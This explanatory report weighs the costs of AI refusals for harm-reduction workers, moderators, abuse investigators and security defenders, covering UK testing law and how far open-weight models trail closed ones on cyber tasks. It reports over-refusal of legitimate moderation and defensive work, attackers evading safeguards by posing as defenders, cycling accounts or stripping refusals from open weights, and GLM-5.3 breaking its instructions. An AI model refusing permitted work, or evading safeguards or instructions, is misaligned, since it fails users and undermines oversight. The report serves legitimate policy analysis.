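The harm from refusing a drug question usually depends on what the person does instead, because most such questions involve no attacker who may gain time, as there is when a model refuses a security team. The person might read TripSit's chart, ask on a forum, believe a dealer or guess. A model's answer is better than a refusal only if it's better than the source the person would otherwise rely on. If the model gets a dose wrong two times in five, a refusal that sends someone to a reliable chart is better than an answer. If the person would guess instead, even a mediocre answer might be safer, provided it erred towards caution.

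A refusal does the most harm when the client has no trained worker to ask. Wang and colleagues point out that stigma and criminal law push people who use drugs towards online help, where volunteers may not be available when someone urgently needs an answer. Where the client lives also matters. When Choo and colleagues asked about two regional towns, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini named local services, Llama 4 suggested services in Melbourne, and DeepSeek's model suggested none.

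Some charities have responded by building their own chatbots. The British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy made Drugbot, which Filter describes as deliberately narrow. It won't discuss buying or making drugs, and it directs people to human help if they mention signs of overdose, a wound or injecting for the first time. The Australian chatbot dib answers only from the Alcohol and Drug Foundation's website, according to TalkingDrugs' *Is there a place for AI in harm reduction*, and drug clinicians and people who have used drugs tested it extensively. These chatbots can avoid many bad refusals and bad answers, but the charity has to pay to build them and keep their advice up to date. One researcher took about four weeks to develop and test the Melbourne clinic's bot.

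None of these studies followed people after a chatbot refused them, so there's no estimate of how many overdoses or infections refusals cause or prevent. Helplines and drug-checking services could start to measure this by asking clients whether they had tried a chatbot, what it told them and what they did next. These surveys could miss people who guessed at an answer after a refusal and came to harm, because the easiest people to reach would be those who went to a service.

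## How do refusals affect content moderators and abuse investigators?

Content moderators usually ask a model to judge a post they already have, whereas harm-reduction workers ask it for information. To judge the post, the model has to read the kind of text its developer trained it to avoid, and it may refuse the task because of what the post says.

### How often do models refuse to label a post?

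In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify 487 memes as hateful or not. It refused 144, or 29.6%. The refused memes included one showing Adolf Hitler, but also a popular and harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

The researchers then sent the 144 pictures again without their captions. GPT-4o mini refused 72 and described the other 72, so they attributed half of the original refusals to the pictures and half to the words. They conclude that two separate filters check the picture and the words before the model processes them together. The result for the pictures is fairly convincing. But the researchers never sent the words alone, so some of the other 72 refusals may have come from the combination of picture and words, or from ordinary variation between attempts.

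*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) also reported refusals in a later test with a stronger model, GPT-5, which refused 261 of 1,178 memes (22.2%). Most of the other models refused hardly any, so a platform using GPT-5 could have avoided most of the refusals by switching models. Switching is much easier for a moderation team than for a company with an intruder in its systems, because the team can compare models in advance.

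Moderators may also want a model to rewrite a post, for example to offer the user a politer version. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to "detoxify" about 47,000 toxic English posts without changing their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one collection of posts to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. The researchers counted a rewrite that came with moral advice as a refusal, so some of the refused posts did get a usable rewrite. Most of the models were small open-weight ones that a large platform would probably not choose today.

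All these figures concern hate speech and offensive language, so a team that handles threats, extremist propaganda or sexual posts can't assume its own rate will be similar.

### Which posts do models refuse?

Im and colleagues also checked whether models refused posts about some groups more often than others. For each subject, they divided its share of the refusals by its share of all the posts, so a score of 1 means that models refused posts on that subject about as often as average. Nationality scored 1.63, religion 1.49 and political ideology 1.36, while gender and sex scored 0.81. At these rates, a model that refuses 10% of posts overall would refuse roughly 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex.

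This could be a problem for a platform that wants to protect migrants or religious minorities, because the model would fail most often on posts that attack them. But the scores don't prove that the models react to nationality itself. The models also refused more posts that a separate toxicity detector rated as severe. The researchers analysed the two factors separately, so if posts about nationality are more toxic than average, that could explain some of the difference.

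Refusals varied by language too. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so language may not be the only reason for the difference.

Im and colleagues used this difference to reduce refusals. They translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back. On one collection, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. This may work well enough for rewriting, if the translation doesn't lose too much, but it's a bad idea for labelling. The researchers suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they often fail to detect unsafe Chinese text, and they would mislabel any hate they failed to detect.

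### What happens to the missing labels?

When a model refuses to label a post, someone has to decide how to handle the unlabeled post. Researchers have handled refusals differently. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) counted a post as hate speech if it triggered the model's guardrails, because the resulting message described the text as hateful or offensive. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which studied how models change the posts they edit, excluded posts that the models refused to edit.

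A moderation team can treat the posts a model refuses to label in several ways, and its choice can distort the results. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and that a model refuses 30% of the hateful posts and 5% of the harmless ones but labels the rest correctly. It has then refused 120 hateful posts and 30 harmless ones.

| What the team does with refused posts | Share of posts that appear hateful | Main error |
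|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 280 of 850 (33%) | The dataset has too few hateful posts |
| Counts them as hateful | 430 of 1,000 (43%) | 30 harmless posts get a hate label |
| Counts them as harmless | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 120 hateful posts stay online |

The true share is 40%, and none of the three methods produces that figure. Leaving the posts out gives a classifier fewer of the training examples it most needs, so this option is less cautious than it may look. If refusals also cluster on nationality and religion, the training data will contain fewer attacks on people for those traits in particular.

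On a live platform, counting refused posts as harmless is probably the most dangerous way to handle them, and it can happen by default. If the software removes only posts labeled "hateful", a post the model refused to label stays up. Selvanayagam and Kurti point out that people could exploit this by adding a picture or phrase they know will make the model refuse.

A platform that treated a model's refusal as proof of abuse could ban someone for reporting abuse. Under rules that the British regulator Ofcom finalised in November 2026, platforms would have to permanently ban adults whom they discover sharing child sexual abuse material or grooming children, with some exceptions. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

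Teams can only deal with the refusals they notice. *PersonaHate* (2026) asked eight models to write hate speech in the voices of invented people, to train detectors. After a keyword filter removed the open refusals, a second filter found that another 8.6% of the outputs were disguised refusals, such as general remarks about hate speech. The rate ranged from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude. The refusals are easy to defend, since a troll could make the same request. But without the second filter, tens of thousands of these texts would probably have reached the labelling stage as samples of hate speech.

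### Classifiers that can't refuse

A platform can sort most of its posts with a traditional moderation classifier, which gives each post a label or a score and can't refuse. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* compares several of these classifiers with large models. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,391 labelled memes, using one gaming graphics card. One that combined a small text model with a small image model judged 72.7% of the test memes correctly, compared with 74.3% for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. The classifier also caught slightly more of the hateful memes than GPT-5 did.

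The comparison favors the classifier, because it was trained on memes from the same collection. On the hardest memes, in which the hate is implied, it got only 38.5% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 78.1%. Large models are therefore still useful for the difficult cases, as long as the team picks one that doesn't refuse to answer.

Changing how a team uses a model can also help. The researchers had one model argue for and against each meme being hateful and a second model judge the arguments, which they report reduced refusals. With GPT-5 as the judge, accuracy rose to 88.1%. GPT-4o also improved by more than eight percentage points, so some of GPT-5's gain probably came from the debate itself and not from fewer refusals.

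*WildGuard* (2024) describes a ready-made, open moderation model that judges whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply is a refusal. The model was designed for conversations with AI models, so a forum or dating app would have to check how well it works on ordinary posts.

Some providers let business customers loosen the filters for hate and sexual content, which prevents some refusals but not those that come from the model's training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) treats error messages and canned replies as signs of a filter. A team can use the same signs to check which kind of refusal it is getting before it pays for another model.

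### What investigators ask for

Abuse investigators need some of the same help as moderators, such as an explanation of a code word in a chat or a summary of ten thousand messages. There is much less evidence about refusals in abuse investigations than in moderation.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2024) tested how well models could spot grooming by showing them parts of conversations between an adult and a child and asking whether the child was at risk. Llama 2 answered that one conversation contained no grooming because the participants were "making each other feel good", and that another was fine because the child was "keen to speak to the adult". ChatGPT 4, PaLM 2 and Claude 2 gave no harmful answers.

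These models are very old, but the example shows that, as with drug questions, a wrong answer can be worse here than a refusal, because an analyst may never recheck a conversation that a model has cleared.

Refusals may be a serious problem for trafficking and domestic-abuse advocates, extremism researchers, journalists and lawyers, but the argument for this relies on reasonable comparisons with similar work, not on measured refusal rates. An advocate's question about how a stalking app survives a restart is similar to a security analyst's question about a run key, and a stalker could ask it too. An extremism researcher who wants a pamphlet translated gives the model text about religion and politics, the subjects on which Im and colleagues found disproportionate refusals. A lawyer's witness statement may describe the rape of a child in detail.

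Refusals may be less common when the task is summarising a statement, because a summary gives nobody a new ability to do harm. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 also almost never declined harmless questions on sensitive subjects. An advocate's account of a refused summary would show that such refusals can happen, but not how often.

### Refusals, terms of use and criminal law

People often blame the model for limits that come from elsewhere. If a children's charity tests whether a chatbot would teach an abuser how to groom a child, a refusal is a good result because it means the safeguard worked.

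The provider's terms may forbid the test even if the model would answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that usage policies generally prohibit attempts to elicit various undesirable outputs, including many that are legal. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so a well-meaning tester could lose their account.

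Criminal law is also an obstacle, because in the UK it is an offence to possess an item containing advice about sexually abusing children. If the chatbot gives such advice and the charity saves the conversation as evidence, keeping the file might be illegal.

If the charity ran an open-weight model on its own computer, it wouldn't risk losing an account and might get fewer refusals, but the criminal law would still apply. Changing the law wouldn't make a hosted model answer or oblige its provider to allow the test.

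The law affects investigators' everyday work mainly when they handle images. An analyst can usually keep the text of a grooming conversation lawfully and may be able to show it to a model. But sending an abuse image to an ordinary chatbot would put illegal material on the provider's servers, so police couldn't treat the chatbot as a normal office tool even if it never refused.

### Testing models for child abuse material

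An AI developer wants to know before release whether its image model can produce child sexual abuse material, but a successful direct test creates an illegal image. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from the industry body Tech Coalition, advises testers to copy what real offenders do "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Testers can't fully do both. They might check separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, but would then have to guess how it responds to a request that combines the two.

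The British government has accepted that this is a problem. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk, so developers couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, also says in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating an image.

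The government responded with a new legal defence in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The Act lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for specified offences. The defence covers child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson writes that it also covers testing whether a model gives advice on grooming. This matters for chatbots, which may never produce an image.

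The Act allows only authorised testers to run these tests. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that testers would work under strict conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A university group or small start-up that wants to test a model therefore needs both regulations that are in force and an authorisation that covers its work.

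The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes some protective work riskier for people without authorisation. It creates an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK government's factsheet on these measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defences. Other organisations would need ministers' permission to study such a model. Only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to a July briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

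Parliament set a looser rule for tools that make fake intimate images than for child abuse material. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives a defence to anyone who can prove that they made or supplied such a tool to prevent, detect or investigate crime. They don't need a minister's approval first. The stricter rule for child abuse material makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher, but it doesn't protect honest researchers whom the government hasn't authorised.

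The defence may not be enough. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to go further. The defence permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do may choose not to apply.

In the United States, Stanford researchers have urged Congress to create a similar protection. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes their proposal for a "safe harbor", which would let technology companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. One of the researchers, Riana Pfefferkorn, also made the case in The New York Times. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a commentary on Pfefferkorn's article, agrees that US law doesn't properly distinguish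 well-meaning testers from malicious users and that this scares companies away from testing. But its author doubts that xAI, the company behind Grok, cares much about making its model safer, and a safe harbor wouldn't help with a company that doesn't.

A recent American ruling protects some private possession of AI-generated abuse images, which may seem to solve the problem. Steven Anderegg was charged with producing, distributing and possessing abuse images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The lower court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided that appeal on 25 August 2026 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, with an opinion by Judge Lee (2026). Gullon-Scott (2026) explains in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the court found a constitutional right to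 possess such images privately at home, provided they show no real person and never leave the house.

The ruling is of little use to a safety team, because its members would be producing images, not just possessing them, and doing so at work. They also couldn't be sure that a generated face didn't belong to a real child. The ruling therefore gives a private collector a clearer defence than a company trying to stop its model from making the images. In Britain neither would have that defence, because making, possessing and distributing such images are all illegal even when they are AI-generated.

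### Who does the extra work?

If a model won't label a post, a person may have to look at it. In the example of 1,000 posts, a team that sent every refused post to its moderators would give them 150, of which 120 (80%) were hateful, compared with 40% of all the posts. The moderators would have to review these posts without the model's labels, and they would see twice as many hateful posts as they would in the same number of posts chosen at random.

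If GPT-5 refused memes at the same rate on a small platform that checked 1,000 a day, about 222 would be left over. A moderator spending 30 seconds on each would need nearly two hours to review them. A large platform can avoid this work by training a classifier or comparing several models, but a volunteer-run forum may have nobody who knows how, so its volunteers would read the posts themselves. Even a custom classifier requires people to view and label the examples it learns from.

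Purpose-built tools can reduce exposure to the worst material. The UK's Border Force can scan a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds. The software compares the phone's files with a police database of millions of images and alerts the officer to any match without showing the pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation's Image Intercept offers similar matching to small businesses.

Matching detects only images that somebody has already found and recorded. It misses new photographs and newly generated images, and it can't interpret a grooming conversation. Ofcom's new rules would also require large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse material in public posts, which takes tools that can classify an image without a recorded match. Small organisations have fewer such tools to choose from, so a refusal from a general model probably hinders them more.

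Refusals may also harm victims, but it's hard to say how much. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material or links to it in 2025, 7% more than the year before. With so many reports, anything that slows analysts down could leave a child waiting longer for help. But a refused summary may add only a few minutes, and warrants, locked phones and overworked detectives can also delay a case.

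The limits on testing could do more harm than refused summaries, because one flaw in a popular image model can harm many people. Offenders use AI to make abuse images of children they know and of past victims, and use such images for blackmail. The UK government warns that the growing volume of generated images could make it harder to identify real children who need help. If a developer skips a test for fear of prosecution and releases a model with a flaw the test could have found, those children are harmed.

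## What do attackers use when a model refuses them?

Cisco Talos complains that refusals slow defenders down while "the adversary pays none of this penalty", because attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. It gives no figures on what attackers actually do. Attackers do have other tools, but Google's threat researchers have watched hackers go to a lot of trouble to use the same hosted models as everyone else, which suggests that switching has drawbacks for them.

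### The alternatives

An attacker's obvious alternative is an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Some open-weight models occasionally refuse, but anyone with the files can train the refusals out and share the altered copy. The developer can't recall that copy or see who is using it.

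Other attackers stay with hosted models and try to persuade them to help, often by posing as defenders. If the provider closes their account, they open another or use somebody else's. According to iAfrica, a news site that summarised Google's findings, exposed access keys have helped create a black market in AI services. The provider may bill the owner of a stolen key for the attacker's use, and perhaps ban the owner too. Criminals also sell AI tools to one another.

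Many attackers wouldn't ask a model to write a new exploit, so its refusal to write one doesn't hinder them. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers have little need for newly discovered flaws while years-old flaws still let them in. These attackers do use AI where it works well, for instance to improve phishing messages and clone websites.

### What Google's researchers saw

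Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is a regular report on how hackers use AI. The November 2025 edition described new malware that uses AI while it runs, which attackers had begun to deploy in real operations. The February 2026 edition reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

The May 2026 edition has the most detail on how hackers get access. Criminals and groups linked to governments were still using commercial models, mostly for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. One group linked to China tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another pooled its Google, Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

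Google also found the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believes someone developed with AI. The exploit let an intruder who had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by alerting the maker. Google doesn't believe they used Gemini, so they may have used another company's hosted model or an open-weight one.

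Some AI-driven attacks have gone further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, the first large one in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a reason to highlight these attacks because it wants the United States to invest more in this area, but Google has no such reason to report that hackers are abusing its own product.

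Google's findings contradict Cisco Talos's claim that state-backed hackers "simply moved" to models of their own after American providers banned them, because at least some kept coming back. However, Google can see what people do with Gemini but not what they do on their own machines, so its reports probably overstate how popular hosted models are with hackers. The May edition also came out before GLM-5.2, and more attackers may have switched since then.

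Governments seem to assume that attackers will get capable AI even if some models refuse them. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

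### What a refusal costs an attacker

An attacker who stays with a well-guarded model loses time, as automated and human testers did when they attacked Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias alone. A determined attacker, however, would try more than simple tricks.

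Google also closes accounts it connects with malicious activity, and hackers have responded with account pools and scripts that register new accounts. Somebody has to write and maintain these tools, but they may not be expensive to use. Several take advantage of free trials, so some attackers may pay less for a model than honest customers do.

The bigger risk may be losing the chance to detect attackers. The provider of a hosted model may be able to see what an attacker is working on, especially if it keeps records of traffic, as Anthropic does. It can't see what an attacker does with GLM-5.3 on their own computer. If a refusal leads a serious attacker to switch, they get a weaker model, but the provider can no longer watch them or warn the intended victim, so refusing doesn't always clearly help defenders.

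### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much switching models hinders an attacker depends mainly on how much worse the alternative is. Evaluators usually express this gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of the best open-weight model and that of the closed model it matches.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and had them attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses GLM-5.3 using an index from the research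 group Epoch AI that combines several cyber benchmarks. The last row of the table comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a December test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
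| Index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Better-defended simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

So the lag is now about four to seven months, a little longer than the four months Epoch AI measured for general ability earlier in the year. But even with a short lag, the difference in what the models can do may be large, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compared models on about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

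In July, open-weight models still hadn't caught up with that jump. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best closed models wrote exploits that could run any code for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 managed this for none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary attacker couldn't have used those models in the same way. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't hinder the tests.

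By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's three new networks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, the model still had plenty of skill left. An attacker can now download a model that performs about as well on these tests as the one Anthropic offered to a small group of vetted organisations in June.

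Meanwhile, closed models have advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 has completed AISI's hardest network.

Open-weight models seem to trail less in basic security knowledge than in keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by the testing company Irregular. An attacker with enough expertise can partly make up for this by taking over when the model gets stuck.

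All of this concerns exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In the software curl, which experts and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

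Refusing to look for flaws therefore probably hinders attackers less than refusing to write exploits. This supports Anthropic's decision in September to let any user have Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws.

### How much harm does a refusal avert?

A refusal averts only the harm that the attacker's next-best tool could not have done. Suppose an attack would cause damage D. Let s be its chance of success with the model that refused, and t its chance with whatever the attacker uses instead. On average, the refusal averts

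(s − t) × D

This is the H in the earlier threshold formula. In July's test on Chrome's engine, s was about 49% (20 out of 41) for the best closed models and t was zero for Kimi K3. Refusing to write such an exploit would therefore have prevented nearly all the harm, provided the attacker had nothing better than Kimi K3. For the request that led to the export controls in June, s and t were about equal, so refusing it prevented almost no harm.

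The value of t rises as open-weight models improve. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) gave security fixes for Firefox to GLM-5.3 when the fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model that refuses to do this protects Firefox users only from attackers who lack $1,000 or don't know how to use GLM-5.3.

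If open-weight models continue to lag by about half a year, refusing a kind of request keeps that ability from most attackers for about that long. This can be very useful if people fix the flaws in the meantime. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing, the developer has much less reason to keep refusing, but defenders will still be refused until the developer changes its rules.

A working exploit also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that someone with one of the Firefox attacks would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert had written that little seemed to have changed. "Black October" then brought many disclosures of critical flaws and reported hacks, and by the end of the month Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous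 about it. If a more capable tool doesn't lead to many more successful attacks, both s and t are lower than benchmarks suggest, and refusals avert less harm.

### Novices, criminals and states

The next-best tool also depends on who the attacker is. A bored teenager may give up when ChatGPT refuses, or may not know that other models behave differently, so a refusal could prevent the whole attack. But a novice doesn't need a server to use an open-weight model, because Moonshot offers Kimi K3 through its own API. Knowing how to use the model in an attack may be harder than getting access to it. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack from a foothold that testers had given it in a poorly defended network. Safeguards on hosted models probably still stop some novices, but there's no good count of how many, and the number should fall as open-weight models get better at working without guidance.

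Organised criminals can pay for computers, stolen accounts and exploits, but they want to make money, and as Sanabria notes, attackers avoid extra work unless they have to do it. If a refusal makes an attack more expensive, some of them will choose an easier victim or go back to old flaws and stolen passwords. That helps organisations with well-protected browsers but does little for those that haven't updated their servers for years. Refusing to write a convincing phishing email has even less effect, because a much weaker model can write one.

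A refusal mainly delays a state attacker, because intelligence agencies have skilled staff and can run large models themselves. Even so, the groups that Google observed went to the trouble of using disposable accounts to reach hosted models, so losing access to the best ones must set them back somewhat. They may lose a few months' lead on the hardest tasks, which could matter a great deal if their target uses those months well.

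### Why don't defenders use the same models?

Some defenders use local models, as Hugging Face did in July, but not always because of refusals. According to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news report, the security firm Crowdfense looks for flaws with local models partly because it fears that a provider might use its findings to train future models.

Price isn't what stops the others from running these models. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus. But those are the prices the models' Chinese developers charge, and a security team may not want to send evidence of a break-in to a company in Beijing.

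A security team that wants to keep its data on its own systems needs hardware that can run the model. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Even at four bits per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Cisco Talos warns that the necessary chips can take months to arrive and that most security teams have nobody who can run such a system. Attackers need the same chips and skills, but they choose when to attack, so they can spend two months setting up a model first. A company that discovers an intruder needs a model that already works.

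Renting is easier. Companies such as Together AI and Baseten will run an open-weight model for a customer without adding refusals of their own. But Cisco Talos says that dedicated machines are often scarce, and that shared ones can bring back both the safeguards and the worries about who else can see the data. Attackers can rent machines too, and those using stolen credit cards care less about keeping the data private.

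Defenders also have to decide whether to trust the model. All the leading open-weight models in these tests are Chinese, and a bank or government department may have purchasing rules that exclude them. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's output. A company that depends on American government contracts might reasonably hesitate to build its defences on Moonshot's model, Kimi, after that accusation.

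*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions. A criminal may not mind if the model ignores a few instructions while breaking into someone else's network, but a hospital using it on its own network could end up with a second emergency.

Companies that avoid Chinese models have to use models that are further behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated in December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability and that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that chose Ergo over Kimi would therefore be another 84 days behind. The difference could be larger or smaller on security tasks, which Raschka didn't measure separately.

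Contracts and licences are a smaller obstacle for most teams. Kimi K3's licence lets a company use the model internally without special conditions, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. A security supplier might also have to ask its clients before running their files through a new model, whereas attackers have no clients to ask and can ignore the licence.

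## Do refusals to defenders tip the balance towards attack?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given what each side can spend. The idea comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack it. If it can spend less, defence has the advantage. Jervis also asked whether it is better to strike first, but most later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, set that question aside.

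Refusals hinder both attackers and analysts, because either has to find another tool when a model refuses. Whether refusals tip the balance towards attack depends on which side they hinder more and on how hard both sides were already working.

### Why the balance changes as both sides do more

Analysts often express the balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio may change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is of little use, because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good.

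They find a similar effect in software. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, and both find them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (N − D)/N. The attacker can therefore expect to end up with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side's effort exceeds what it takes to find them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a program with ten flaws as their example. The formula gives these results when both sides search equally hard:

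| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Flaws only the attacker knows about, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because two random searches rarely find the same flaw. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, it helps the defender. Better bug-finding tools could therefore favour attackers for a while and defenders later, even if both sides always have the same tools.

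The formula implies that refusals can help the attacker even when they hinder both sides equally. Suppose they halve each side's effort. If each would have found two flaws, each now finds one, and the attacker's expected total falls from 1.6 to 0.9. But if each would have found eight, each now finds four, and the attacker's expected total rises from 1.6 to 2.4. Equal refusals would therefore protect software that nobody has searched thoroughly but endanger software that defenders had nearly finished fixing.

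It's hard to tell which of these describes real software. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that complex programs contain an effectively endless supply of flaws. If so, defenders may never get past the halfway point. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Either Mozilla is running out of flaws to find, or there were far more than anyone thought. Counts from later versions should make it easier to tell which.

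Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. There is some evidence of this in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, in which Bagnall (2026) estimates that the file-sharing program Samba receives more than one report for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. However, most people who report bugs are on the defenders' side, so attackers may still be finding different ones.

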